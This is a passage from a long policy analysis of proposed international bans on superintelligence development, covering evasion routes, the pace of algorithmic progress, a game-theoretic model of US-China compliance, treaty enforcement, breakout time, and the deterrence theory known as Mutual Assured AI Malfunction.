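Better training data could be a serious gap in a ban. Patel and Han compared methods and datasets since 2019 in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). Their results suggest that better data may have mattered more than better models, although they call the simplest version of that conclusion naive. Someone can improve a dataset by filtering out poor text or by having an existing model write new text. The second method needs inference, which the proposed bans would mostly leave legal. MIRI's research restrictions could forbid this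 work, but inspectors would struggle to distinguish it from ordinary chatbot use.

A violator could also use distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities and took about 3 percent as much computation to train. But distillation alone doesn't make the small model more capable than the larger one. If a ban kept anyone from training more capable models to imitate, distillation would spread today's abilities without creating a superintelligence. The violator would also lack the data that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on.

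Koopmanschap and Barten leave it to future research to measure how much a research ban would slow the fall in computing requirements. Suppose that under a ban, algorithmic gains that now take one year took ten. The requirement would then take 63 years to fall from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP if the original rate was threefold a year, 39 years if it was sixfold and 17 years if it was sixtyfold. Even at the fastest rate, governments would have time to develop better inspections and revise the limits.

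But it is optimistic to assume that progress would slow to a tenth of its rate. If progress is proportional to the square root of effort, slowing it to a tenth would require the largest cut in research that Scher expects, to 1 percent. With his smallest cut, to 10 percent, the three times would be 20, 12 and 5 years. The calculation also assumes that AI systems don't replace the researchers whom the ban removed, and that progress stays smooth. With progress at a tenth of the threefold rate, another discovery as large as the transformer would shorten the 63 years by 18 as soon as violators adopted it.

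### What happens when a ban ends

Some critics fear a ban would make progress more dangerous when it resumed. Without a ban, developers train a series of gradually stronger models, and people can discover each one's faults before the next arrives. During a ban, chips and ideas would accumulate. Once it ended, developers could use them all at once, and the first new model might be far more capable than anything people had experience with.

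If MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP disappeared, existing hardware would be enough for a very large jump in the size of training runs. The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. At 40 percent of peak speed, it could reach the limit in about half an hour. In three months, it could complete a run of nearly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than a thousand times as large as DeepSeek-R1's.

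Continued progress during the halt would make the jump larger. Over ten years at today's rates, cheaper hardware would multiply the effective computing power a dollar buys by about 54, and algorithms improving threefold each year would multiply it by another 59,000. If the ban slowed both trends to a tenth of their speed, the combined factor would be only 4.5, the same as one year of progress today. A ban on large training runs alone is therefore much more vulnerable to this objection than MIRI's draft, which also restricts research on algorithms and chips.

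Developers would also have made those gains without a ban, and probably larger ones. A ban adds the danger that several steps might arrive together. Governments could avoid this by raising the limit gradually. If they raised it tenfold each year, they would take three years to go from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, and could stop if a model behaved badly. Scher and colleagues suggest that, after the halt, a single project under global monitoring might cautiously continue development, which would make gradual steps easier to enforce.

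None of this would help if the agreement collapsed. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders who suspected a secret project might have to choose between tolerating the risk and abandoning the agreement so that they could build superintelligence themselves. If they abandoned it, several governments could restart development at once with large stocks of chips, and each would have a reason to skip the smaller steps. The sudden-jump objection is much stronger against a ban that might collapse than against one that governments can end in an orderly way.

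### What a delay would have to achieve

Most advocates argue that even a temporary ban is valuable if people use the time to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues think a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want governments to prepare for one lasting decades because nobody knows how hard the problem is. If nothing improved during the halt, it would only postpone the danger. People would gain some years of safety but go without whatever medicines and other benefits better AI might have brought.

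Their main condition for ending the halt concerns alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals that people intend. They suggest waiting until researchers have had years of success in solving alignment problems and experts agree that their methods would work for superintelligence. They would also require strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems. Governments might add requirements to deal with mass unemployment or the concentration of power.

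The alignment condition partly conflicts with the ban. Researchers could study existing models and train small new ones, but Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in more capable systems, which the ban would forbid. Methods that work on weaker models might not work on stronger ones. Researchers would need either a theory good enough to predict how stronger systems would behave, or a cautious relaxation of the limits that let them test their methods in stages.

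Some people hope to shorten the delay by having AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble, though they accept that a very cautious version might work. They argue that the first systems able to help may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones would be dangerous unless researchers had already aligned them.

As the computing requirement fell, inspectors would have to find smaller sites to give the same protection. If it fell threefold each year, inspectors who could find a site with 10,000 chips today would have to find one with about 370 chips three years later. If it fell at a tenth of that speed, they would have to find one with about 7,200. They would also need an estimated two or three years to put tamper-resistant devices on known chips. A ban that lasted only until a secret project could build superintelligence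 with a small cluster might end before much of this work was complete.

How far a ban must slow research depends on how long it has to last. Suppose governments want to ensure that, for the next 30 years, 16 H100s cannot train the example system within a year. They would have to hold algorithmic progress to about 26 percent of its present speed if the computing requirement now falls threefold each year, 16 percent if it falls sixfold, or 7 percent if it falls sixtyfold. Under the square-root assumption, research effort would have to drop to about 7, 2.5 or 0.5 percent of its present level. The first two figures are within the range that Scher expects a ban to achieve, and the third is below it. A five-year halt is far less demanding. At the threefold rate, those 16 chips would still be too few after five years even if the ban did not slow research at all, though a larger hidden site could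 have succeeded by then.

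## Would China comply?

A halt works only if every country that could break it complies, and critics worry most about China. MIRI estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up within about six months of an American halt. The American bill could also take effect without China's agreement. Many critics conclude that a ban would give China the lead.

Other measures also show a small gap. Epoch AI calculated early in 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by four to fourteen months since 2023, with an average of seven. In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected Chinese models to soon match the leading American ones at finding software security flaws. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, believes the United States is ahead but China is close enough to think it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

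China is further behind in chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they were still allowed to buy, because they were trying to develop their own, and that they were "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He was defending American export controls, so he had a reason to describe the gap as large.

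Overtaking the US would probably be harder for Chinese developers than catching up, because they would soon run out of new American models to copy. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology.

Being behind the United States also gives China a reason to want a ban that binds both countries, since the ban would stop its rival from advancing. But Chinese officials might see such a ban as an American attempt to make the lead permanent.

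### Refusing to sign, or signing and cheating

People who say that China wouldn't comply may mean either that it would refuse to sign or that it would sign, let the United States stop, and secretly build superintelligence. These predictions attribute different beliefs to China's leaders.

Chinese leaders who refused a ban would presumably think that a halt would harm China more than it helped, or that the Americans would cheat. Leaders who signed in order to cheat would want the Americans to stop, and would have to believe that they could hide a large project and that the resulting superintelligence would probably obey them. A leader who expected any superintelligence to kill him would have no reason to build one in secret.

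The ban's advocates rely on this last point in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They say that critics are imagining leaders who see a 95 percent chance that AI will bring its creator great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance that it will kill everyone. They concede that some government might take that gamble, but they think the real odds are far worse and that leaders who understood them would want a treaty for their own survival. If they are right, China's compliance depends mostly on how dangerous its leaders believe AI to be.

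In a simple model, China and the United States each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 60. If only one races, it wins and gets 100, while the other gets 0. If both race, they share the gains and get 40 each. Whenever anyone races, there is a chance *p* of a catastrophe worth −1,000 to each country. The numbers are invented and are the same for both countries.

If the United States holds back and China races, China can expect

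100 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p* = 100 − 1,100*p*.

This is more than 60 only if *p* is below 40/1,100, or about 3.6 percent. If the United States races, China can expect −1,000*p* from holding back and 40 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* from racing, so racing is better however dangerous it is. China would face the same risk of catastrophe either way, and by racing it gets a share of the gains if there is no catastrophe.

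| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races | Both hold back | China races alone | Only the US races | Both race | China should hold back if the chance that the US is racing is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 89 | −10 | 30 | Never |
| 5% | 60 | 45 | −50 | −12 | 28% |
| 10% | 60 | −10 | −100 | −64 | 66% |
| 25% | 60 | −175 | −250 | −220 | 89% |

The middle columns show what China can expect. At 1 percent, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer a mutual halt to a mutual race. A treaty would need outside enforcement to last.

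If both governments put the danger above 3.6 percent, a mutual halt is stable, because neither gains by leaving it. But a mutual race is stable too, because neither gains by stopping alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each government wants to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. The last column shows the confidence required, which falls as a government's estimate of the danger rises. Chinese leaders who put the danger at 5 percent should race if they see a 30 percent chance that the Americans are racing, but those who put it at 25 percent should hold back even if they think the Americans are probably racing.

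With these numbers, leaders who put the danger at 5 percent, as in the advocates' example, wouldn't race against a rival who had stopped. But if the prize for winning alone were worth 200, racing would be the better choice at any danger below about 12 percent.

Whether China would refuse to sign depends on how much its leaders value a mutual halt. If they value it at 60, they would prefer a halt they trusted to a shared race even if there were no danger. If they are counting on advanced AI for economic growth, they might value a mutual halt at only 30. They would then refuse to sign if they thought the danger was below about 1 percent. Between 1 and 6.4 percent, they would want to sign but would gain by cheating. Above 6.4 percent, they would gain by keeping their word, provided they trusted Washington. The critics' two predictions therefore fit leaders with slightly different views of the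 danger, and both require leaders who think it is small.

Cheating also has to go undetected to succeed. On the original numbers, if Beijing puts the danger at 2 percent, successful cheating is worth 78. If inspectors expose the project early, the agreement collapses and both countries race, which is worth only about 19. Cheating is then worse than complying once the chance of exposure is above roughly 31 percent, even if nobody punishes China in any other way. Leaders who saw no danger would cheat only if their chance of keeping the secret were above one in three. A government that hid its data centers well might have a better chance, so inspection would matter most if Beijing were complacent about the danger.

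Fear of the United States could make a halt much less stable. If Chinese leaders thought that losing the race would mean American domination, and valued that at −500 instead of 0, then at a danger of 10 percent they should hold back only if the chance of American cheating was below about 13 percent, instead of 66 percent. But two hurried racers may be more dangerous than one. With the original payoffs, if a second racer raised the danger from 10 to 14 percent, China would do slightly better by holding back even while the Americans raced.

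### What China's leaders have said

Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows what value of *p* it would choose, but its public statements suggest *p* isn't zero. At a meeting with Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Xi Jinping said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it always under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the official Chinese account. Chinese diplomats have used similar language since at least October 2023, when they published the Global AI Governance Initiative. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leaders, that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities, and he called for systems to give early warning of the risks and respond to emergencies. That September, Chinese regulators endorsed a safety framework that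 listed the loss of human control among the dangers.

None of this commits China to stopping. "Human control" can mean that nobody should build a system that people can't control, which is close to what the advocates want. It can also mean that developers should build superintelligence and keep it under control. A company confident in its methods could endorse the phrase and keep working on superintelligence.

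China's industrial policy favors further AI development. A 2017 national plan set the goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. At the 2025 Politburo session, Xi also called for self-reliance in AI, including in chips and basic software. The government's "AI Plus" program, announced that August, aims to have AI devices and agents in use across more than 90 percent of their intended market by 2030. Much of this program promotes AI use in factories, hospitals and offices, which MIRI's draft would still allow with existing models. Beijing would have to give up the better models it expects, but a country that mainly wanted useful applications would lose less from a ban than one that mainly wanted superintelligence.

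Chinese officials also support international governance of AI, though not necessarily the kind that a ban would need. It would be much easier for China to agree on who should make the rules than to accept a rule that closed its own laboratories. In September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the United Nations should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* reports that Xi said in July that no single country should dominate AI. China has reasons unrelated to superintelligence to favor the UN, since it has a veto in the Security Council and many friendly governments in the General Assembly. It might prefer the 15-seat council in MIRI's companion draft to one that started with only China and the United States.

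In September 2026, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Neither China nor the United States signed, Gulf News reported. Chinese officials may have objected to the wording, or to acting without the Americans, but they did not endorse even measures much milder than a ban.

Some leading Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, later signed the Statement on Superintelligence. A ban therefore has respected supporters in China, although they don't have the power to impose one.

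A ban would conflict with the stated goals of some Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate aim was superintelligence. To comply, Beijing would have to restrain some of its most successful companies. American companies have announced the same ambitions, so these statements aren't evidence that China in particular would cheat.

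Together, the statements make it hard to argue that China's leaders dismiss the danger. But they contain no sign that the leaders think the danger is high enough to justify a halt, and the model suggests that whether they think so is the important question.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and announced no joint commitments. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little more happened until May 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a regular dialogue. Bessent said then that his priority was to keep powerful models from "non-state actors", TAG24 reported. That goal is a natural place for two rivals to start, because it restricts terrorists and criminals without restricting either government.

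In July Quartz (2026) reported that China wanted technical discussions rather than political ones. Bessent and a Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led the first exchange in September as part of their trade negotiations. After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Trump said that Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the Chinese foreign ministry replied only that it respected the American wording.

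The incident channel is meant for events such as an AI agent from one country breaking into the other's computers, where the victim might mistake an accident for an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own major AI companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which ones to share. Both steps would help support a ban, since inspectors would need the same kind of reporting. But a hotline for accidents is most useful to governments that expect AI development to continue.

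Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out an agenda for the November round of China-US AI talks in 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted the two countries to agree on how to classify risks and on what each must report and how quickly, and to involve more countries. It also wanted consequences for failing to report an incident, which would go beyond a voluntary promise, but it did not propose a limit on training.

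When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne, Bessent called this one of the main achievements of the trip but added that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead. Neither government has explained how anyone would check the pledge, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Officials scheduled the next session of the US-China AI dialogue for November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

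Experts who follow these talks don't expect them to lead to a ban soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow. But he thinks the dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence in each other. In the model, those are the two changes that would make a mutual halt more likely.

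### China's treaty record

China has generally accepted inspections under the weapons treaties it has joined. It joined the NPT in 1992, and in 2002 it became the first of the treaty's five recognized nuclear powers to bring an Additional Protocol into force, though these powers accept far less inspection than other members do. International inspectors have made hundreds of visits to Chinese sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention. China signed the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests but has not ratified it, and neither has the United States.

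China has behaved differently when it thought its sovereignty was at stake. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea, under a treaty that China had ratified, and Beijing declared the ruling void. A superintelligence ban would raise both technical and sovereignty issues, because foreigners would be counting chips inside data centers that Beijing considers vital to its security.

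The most instructive case concerns CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. It damages the ozone layer, and under the 1987 Montreal Protocol treaty, developing countries including China had to stop producing it by 2010. In 2018 American government scientists reported that worldwide emissions had been rising for several years, so someone was probably making it again. An environmental group then found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal substitutes. In 2019 an international team used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces.

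Chinese authorities inspected factories and shut down illegal production, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen back to roughly their earlier level. There is no good evidence that the national government ordered or wanted the violations. Businesses broke the rules to save money, and local officials failed to stop them. This suggests a possibility that the usual objection leaves out, which is that Beijing could sign an agreement in good faith and someone else in China could still break it.

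The case is an encouraging precedent because China corrected the problem after foreigners exposed it. It is also worrying, because the violations had gone on for about five years, ten times as long as the lead that MIRI's drafters think the United States has. AI inspectors would also be at a disadvantage compared with the scientists, because the gas drifted across the sea to the scientists' instruments, while no sensor in South Korea can detect a training run in Hebei. Still, a frontier training run needs far more expensive equipment than a foam factory does, so fewer people could attempt one without the national government's knowledge.

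### Inspection in a one-party state

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* proposes that each country set up an AI regulator with adequate independence from political decisions. No Chinese regulator has that independence, because the Communist Party controls the government, the courts and the regulators. A Chinese AI regulator could investigate or close a laboratory only if the party's leadership allowed it.

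Local officials may also weaken enforcement by protecting companies that bring jobs and prestige, since Beijing has long rewarded them for economic growth. During a national campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, some officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. The practice declined after Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities. Officials in a city proud of its AI company might similarly delay an inspection or soften a report.

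Yet centralized power would also make a ban easier to impose. If Xi decided that superintelligence was too dangerous to build, he could probably stop Chinese companies faster than an American president could stop American ones. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from going public two days before its shares were due to begin trading. It would have been the largest initial public offering in history. Ant could not delay the decision with years of litigation or lobby an opposition party to reverse it. The Party committees inside many technology companies could also watch for violations of a ban.

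If China's leader decided to cheat, his powers would also help him conceal it. A Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret project could face espionage charges, and since 2023 the espionage law has covered a wide range of documents and data related to national security. China has no independent newspapers to publish her story or independent courts to protect her, so inspectors would get much less help from whistleblowers. China has also withheld embarrassing information from international investigators. Scientists advising the World Health Organization on the origin of COVID-19 complained in 2025 that China still hadn't provided data they had requested.

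A workable agreement would have to rely less on Chinese regulators and informants and more on international inspectors with direct access to the chips. China's civilian nuclear industry provides a precedent. IAEA inspectors work there alongside agencies that answer to Party-led ministries. The agencies are competent, though not independent, and the inspectors can make their own measurements. Whether Beijing would allow similar inspections at its most advanced AI sites is unknown, because nobody has asked it to as part of an agreement that would bind the United States equally.

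### Beijing's reasons to doubt Washington

An official in Beijing could raise the same objection about the United States, and would currently have more direct evidence for it. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He compared people who warn that AI could kill everyone to people who had warned about global warming. He promised to encourage the technology and "not rein it in", and the day before the speech he had written "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he repeated his opposition to global rules in Shenzhen on the day he met Xi.

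Trump's remarks are those of a leader who puts the danger near zero, and in the model such a leader races no matter what his rival does. A Chinese government that believed Trump would have to race too, even if it put the danger at 25 percent. So China's current AI development is weak evidence about whether it would join a ban that the United States supported.

American policy on chips adds to the suspicion. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips in other countries. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures. After years of such controls, Chinese officials could easily see an American proposal to count and limit AI chips as another attempt to hold their country back. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, told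 AFP that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere of the AI talks. Negotiators can keep chips out of talks about a hotline, but a treaty that limits computing has to cover them.

The United States has also left agreements that other countries were keeping. It withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was meeting its commitments, and it has left the Paris climate agreement twice. An American president can usually abandon an international agreement without a vote in Congress, and Trump has about two years left in office, so Beijing would have to wonder what his successor would do. Beijing would also want inspectors in American data centers, including some that do military work, and American officials who ask whether China would accept foreign inspectors seldom say whether they would allow this.

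A domestic law like the one Sanders and Casar propose could ease some of these doubts. A later president could not repeal it alone, and it would place American companies under a criminal prohibition that Chinese diplomats could read. The United States would give up some of its lead to make its promise more believable. If MIRI's estimate is right, it would have about six months to find out whether China would follow.

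## What could be done to a country that broke the ban?

Sanctions have not made North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, and critics fear that penalties would also fail to stop a country that broke a superintelligence ban. Detecting a violation is useless unless somebody makes the violator stop. A determined government can endure mild penalties, and the harshest ones risk war, possibly nuclear war.

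The advocates accept that force might be necessary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote in a 2023 TIME essay that countries should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) quotes him. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that such a strike could lead to war, but argues that saving the human race would justify the risk.

### From a question to an airstrike

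Under MIRI's draft, a government that suspects another of breaking the ban first asks it for an explanation. The suspected government has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer is unconvincing, the Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, and the country must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force.

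These early steps would help most when a government had made a mistake or missed a violation by one of its own companies. They would be less effective against the United States or China. Scher and colleagues require the council to approve challenge inspections by consensus, even when a member is the suspect, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft that accompanies If Anyone Builds It requires only a majority of its 15-member council. A great power could still refuse to admit inspectors, although its refusal would be a warning sign.

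The next steps would be trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto any action against themselves. Sanctions are also slow. The Security Council first imposed them on Iran's nuclear program in 2006, and Iran agreed to strict limits only in 2015. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher 2025) notes that every UN member is supposed to enforce the sanctions on North Korea, but a number of countries have violated them.

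As a last resort, the draft authorizes "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Any member with credible evidence could act without waiting for the council's permission. It would have to announce its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The council would review the attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues base these actions on the right of self-defense in the UN Charter, but lawyers disagree about how far that right extends to threats that are still developing.

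The members would also promise not to retaliate against a justified attack or treat it as aggression. But a government that had already broken the agreement in order to build superintelligence would have little reason to keep that promise.

| Measure | Against a small state | Against a company | Against a great power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and inspections | Stronger countries can press it to admit inspectors | Its own government can search it | It can refuse |
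| Export controls on chips | Very effective, unless it already has a large stock | Effective if its suppliers obey | Slow, because it has a large stock and may have factories |
| Sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans | Painful, but North Korea has endured them | Often fatal, since it needs banks, customers and staff | Expensive for both sides |
| Sabotage or seizure of chips | Likely to delay the project | Police can do it | Likely to delay the project and provoke retaliation |
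| Military strikes | Can destroy sites whose location is known | Rarely needed | Can destroy known sites but may start a nuclear war |

A company is the easiest target because it depends on a government's protection. The American bill's prison terms would probably stop a company in the United States. If a foreign government shelters the company, the problem becomes how to deal with that government.

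### Countries that never join

A country that stays out of the agreement has broken no promise, but the draft would let members use force against it as they could against a violator. MIRI argues that a ban could still work with such countries outside it, as long as they have few chips. The coalition would first offer them access to its computing power for permitted uses, and would help poorer countries with the costs of joining. Those that refused could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, and members would ban imports of their AI services. The chips they already had would gradually wear out. Researchers who moved there to continue forbidden work would risk arrest.

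Export controls are the best part of this plan because they take away the means to build superintelligence and do not depend on changing anyone's mind. They would work against most countries, but less well against one that had bought many chips before the ban began. MIRI considers it vital that such countries join, and it expects most of them to do so because they depend on trade and technology from the United States, China or both. This is plausible for the Gulf states, which have been building large data centers with American chips.

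Russia is a harder case because it has nuclear weapons and has endured heavy Western sanctions since 2022, helped by trade with China. A coalition that included China would therefore have much more influence over Russia than the West has had alone. Russia has few advanced AI chips, but if it collected enough to build superintelligence, nobody could safely seize them.

MIRI also concedes that the coalition could break up if one outsider rushed to build superintelligence. Members would probably try to sabotage the project. If they were unsure they could stop it and had enough chips of their own, they might abandon the agreement and join the race.

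### How long would a violator need?

Breakout time is how long a country would take to build a forbidden technology after deciding to break an agreement. The 2015 nuclear deal was designed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb, so that other governments would have time to respond.

MIRI's draft could leave much less time, because the chips would still exist and already be in large data centers. Suppose again that a dangerous system takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train, and that a government expels the inspectors from a site the size of Colossus 2 in Memphis. At 40 percent of peak speed, training would take about three weeks. Other governments could wait six of those days for an answer to their question and then for access to the site. If the system needed 10²⁸ FLOP, they would have more than six months. These figures leave out experiments, failed runs and post-training, so a real project would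 take longer.

Scher and colleagues could have proposed scrapping the chips and their supply chain, which would have lengthened the warning to a decade or more. But they wanted to keep today's AI available and to offer a plan that governments might accept. They are optimistic that good verification and a firm willingness to enforce the rules would make up for the shorter warning.

If a country could build superintelligence within weeks of breaking the ban, sanctions that take years to work would come too late, and other governments would be left with sabotage or force. Destroying the chips would make the ban more expensive in peacetime, but a violator would then need more time, which would make a war over the ban less likely.

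Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centers that would let either country permanently shut down the other's chips. Alternatively, new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Either method could end a breakout without bombing, if the violator could not disable it first. Each government would also have to trust its rival not to use the switch in some other dispute.

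The draft requires a withdrawing country to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. A government leaving to build superintelligence would keep the chips, though one leaving for an unrelated reason might comply.

*AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes setting the limits of a pause so that a violator would need an estimated two to three years to build a dangerous system. The estimate could easily be wrong, so the margin is meant to ensure that the true figure is at least one year. Better models shorten the breakout time because they help with the research, so the post tentatively recommends destroying the parameters of the most capable ones, including GPT-6. But it estimates that the best open-weight models, which nobody can recall, are only six to eight months behind the leading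 closed ones. If 10²⁷ FLOP were enough to build a dangerous system, MIRI's draft would fall far short of the two-year target.

### Would rivals attack without a treaty?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments would stop a rival's bid for superintelligence even if no agreement required them to. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

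If one country came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would have two reasons to sabotage the project. The country might lose control of the system, which would endanger every other country, or it might keep control and use the system to find its rivals' nuclear submarines or shoot down their missiles, and could then dominate them. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage would be relatively easy, by methods that range from secretly spoiling a training run to bombing a data center. A government that expects such an attack should be deterred from attempting the project. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe that it already exists. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens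 inside them.

They want countries to keep competing in AI and are not proposing a ban. But if they are right, those enforcing a ban would be acting partly out of self-interest, which would make their threats more believable.

The main difficulty is deciding what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks has suggested that the trigger be thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He expects that this research would take months to produce superintelligence and would be visible to rivals. *Refining MAIM*, an essay whose author does not speak for all of MIRI, objects that the research might succeed much faster and that waiting for it to begin leaves almost no margin for error. Progress toward automation is also gradual, so no particular level would obviously justify a missile strike, and a foreign government would have trouble measuring the level. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using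 the threat of attack to obtain inspections, but governments would need those inspections to know when to attack.

A ban would reduce this problem. The essay recommends drawing the line much earlier, for instance at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them. Under MIRI's draft, expelling inspectors from a large data center would be an unmistakable violation and would happen before the forbidden training began.

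An attack might also fail to stop the project. Developers keep copies of a model as they train it, so after sabotage they can return to an earlier copy. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran, probably damaged only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. *Refining MAIM* describes exercises its author observed, in which players acting as the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed the projects but never stopped them.

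Bombing works better against one large building than against many small ones, and a government that expected an attack could spread its chips out or put them underground. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain. After the United States bombed it and two other sites in June 2025, American estimates of the delay to Iran's program ranged from a few months to two years. A buried data center would be easier to disable in one respect, because an attacker could hit its power lines and cooling equipment without reaching the chips. The country could repair these, though it might take months, so the attacker would have to be ready to strike again.

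If sabotage only causes delay, a government may threaten to punish its rival by attacking targets unrelated to AI, which makes a wider war more likely. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers critics of deterrence theory, which predicts that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. History gives this prediction mixed support. Governments have bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had nuclear weapons. But between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, knew that the Soviet Union wanted its own, and did not attack. Since then, no country has bombed the weapons program of a state that already had nuclear weapons.

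### A leader who doubts the danger

The advocates expect leaders who understand the danger to want a treaty, so they hope governments will rarely need to use force. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders know nobody would win a nuclear war.

This is convincing for a leader who shares the advocates' view. But North Korea's leaders built nuclear weapons in defiance of most of the world because they believed the weapons would make them safer. A leader who thought his engineers could control a superintelligence might see it the same way. The advocates reply that he would still have to fear the coalition, and that he probably wouldn't defy the United States, China, Russia and other powers if they all said clearly that they would treat his project as a threat to their lives.

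The earlier model of a race partly supports this reply. A leader who puts the danger at 2 percent values racing alone at 78 and a mutual halt at 60. If being stopped by the coalition would leave him with −100, he should comply when he sees more than about a 10 percent chance of it. But if he believes that without superintelligence his enemies will overthrow him, and he values that at −500, a threat of that size would not deter him, because even certain defeat at −100 looks better than complying.

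The coalition must also be willing to act. Suppose a great power's project has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a strike would halve that chance but carry a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. The strike reduces the overall expected harm only if the catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as the war. Most people would probably say that human extinction meets that condition. If the attacking government put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent instead, the catastrophe would have to be more than 20 times as bad as the war. A country that broke the ban and thought its rivals were only slightly worried might reasonably expect them to back down.

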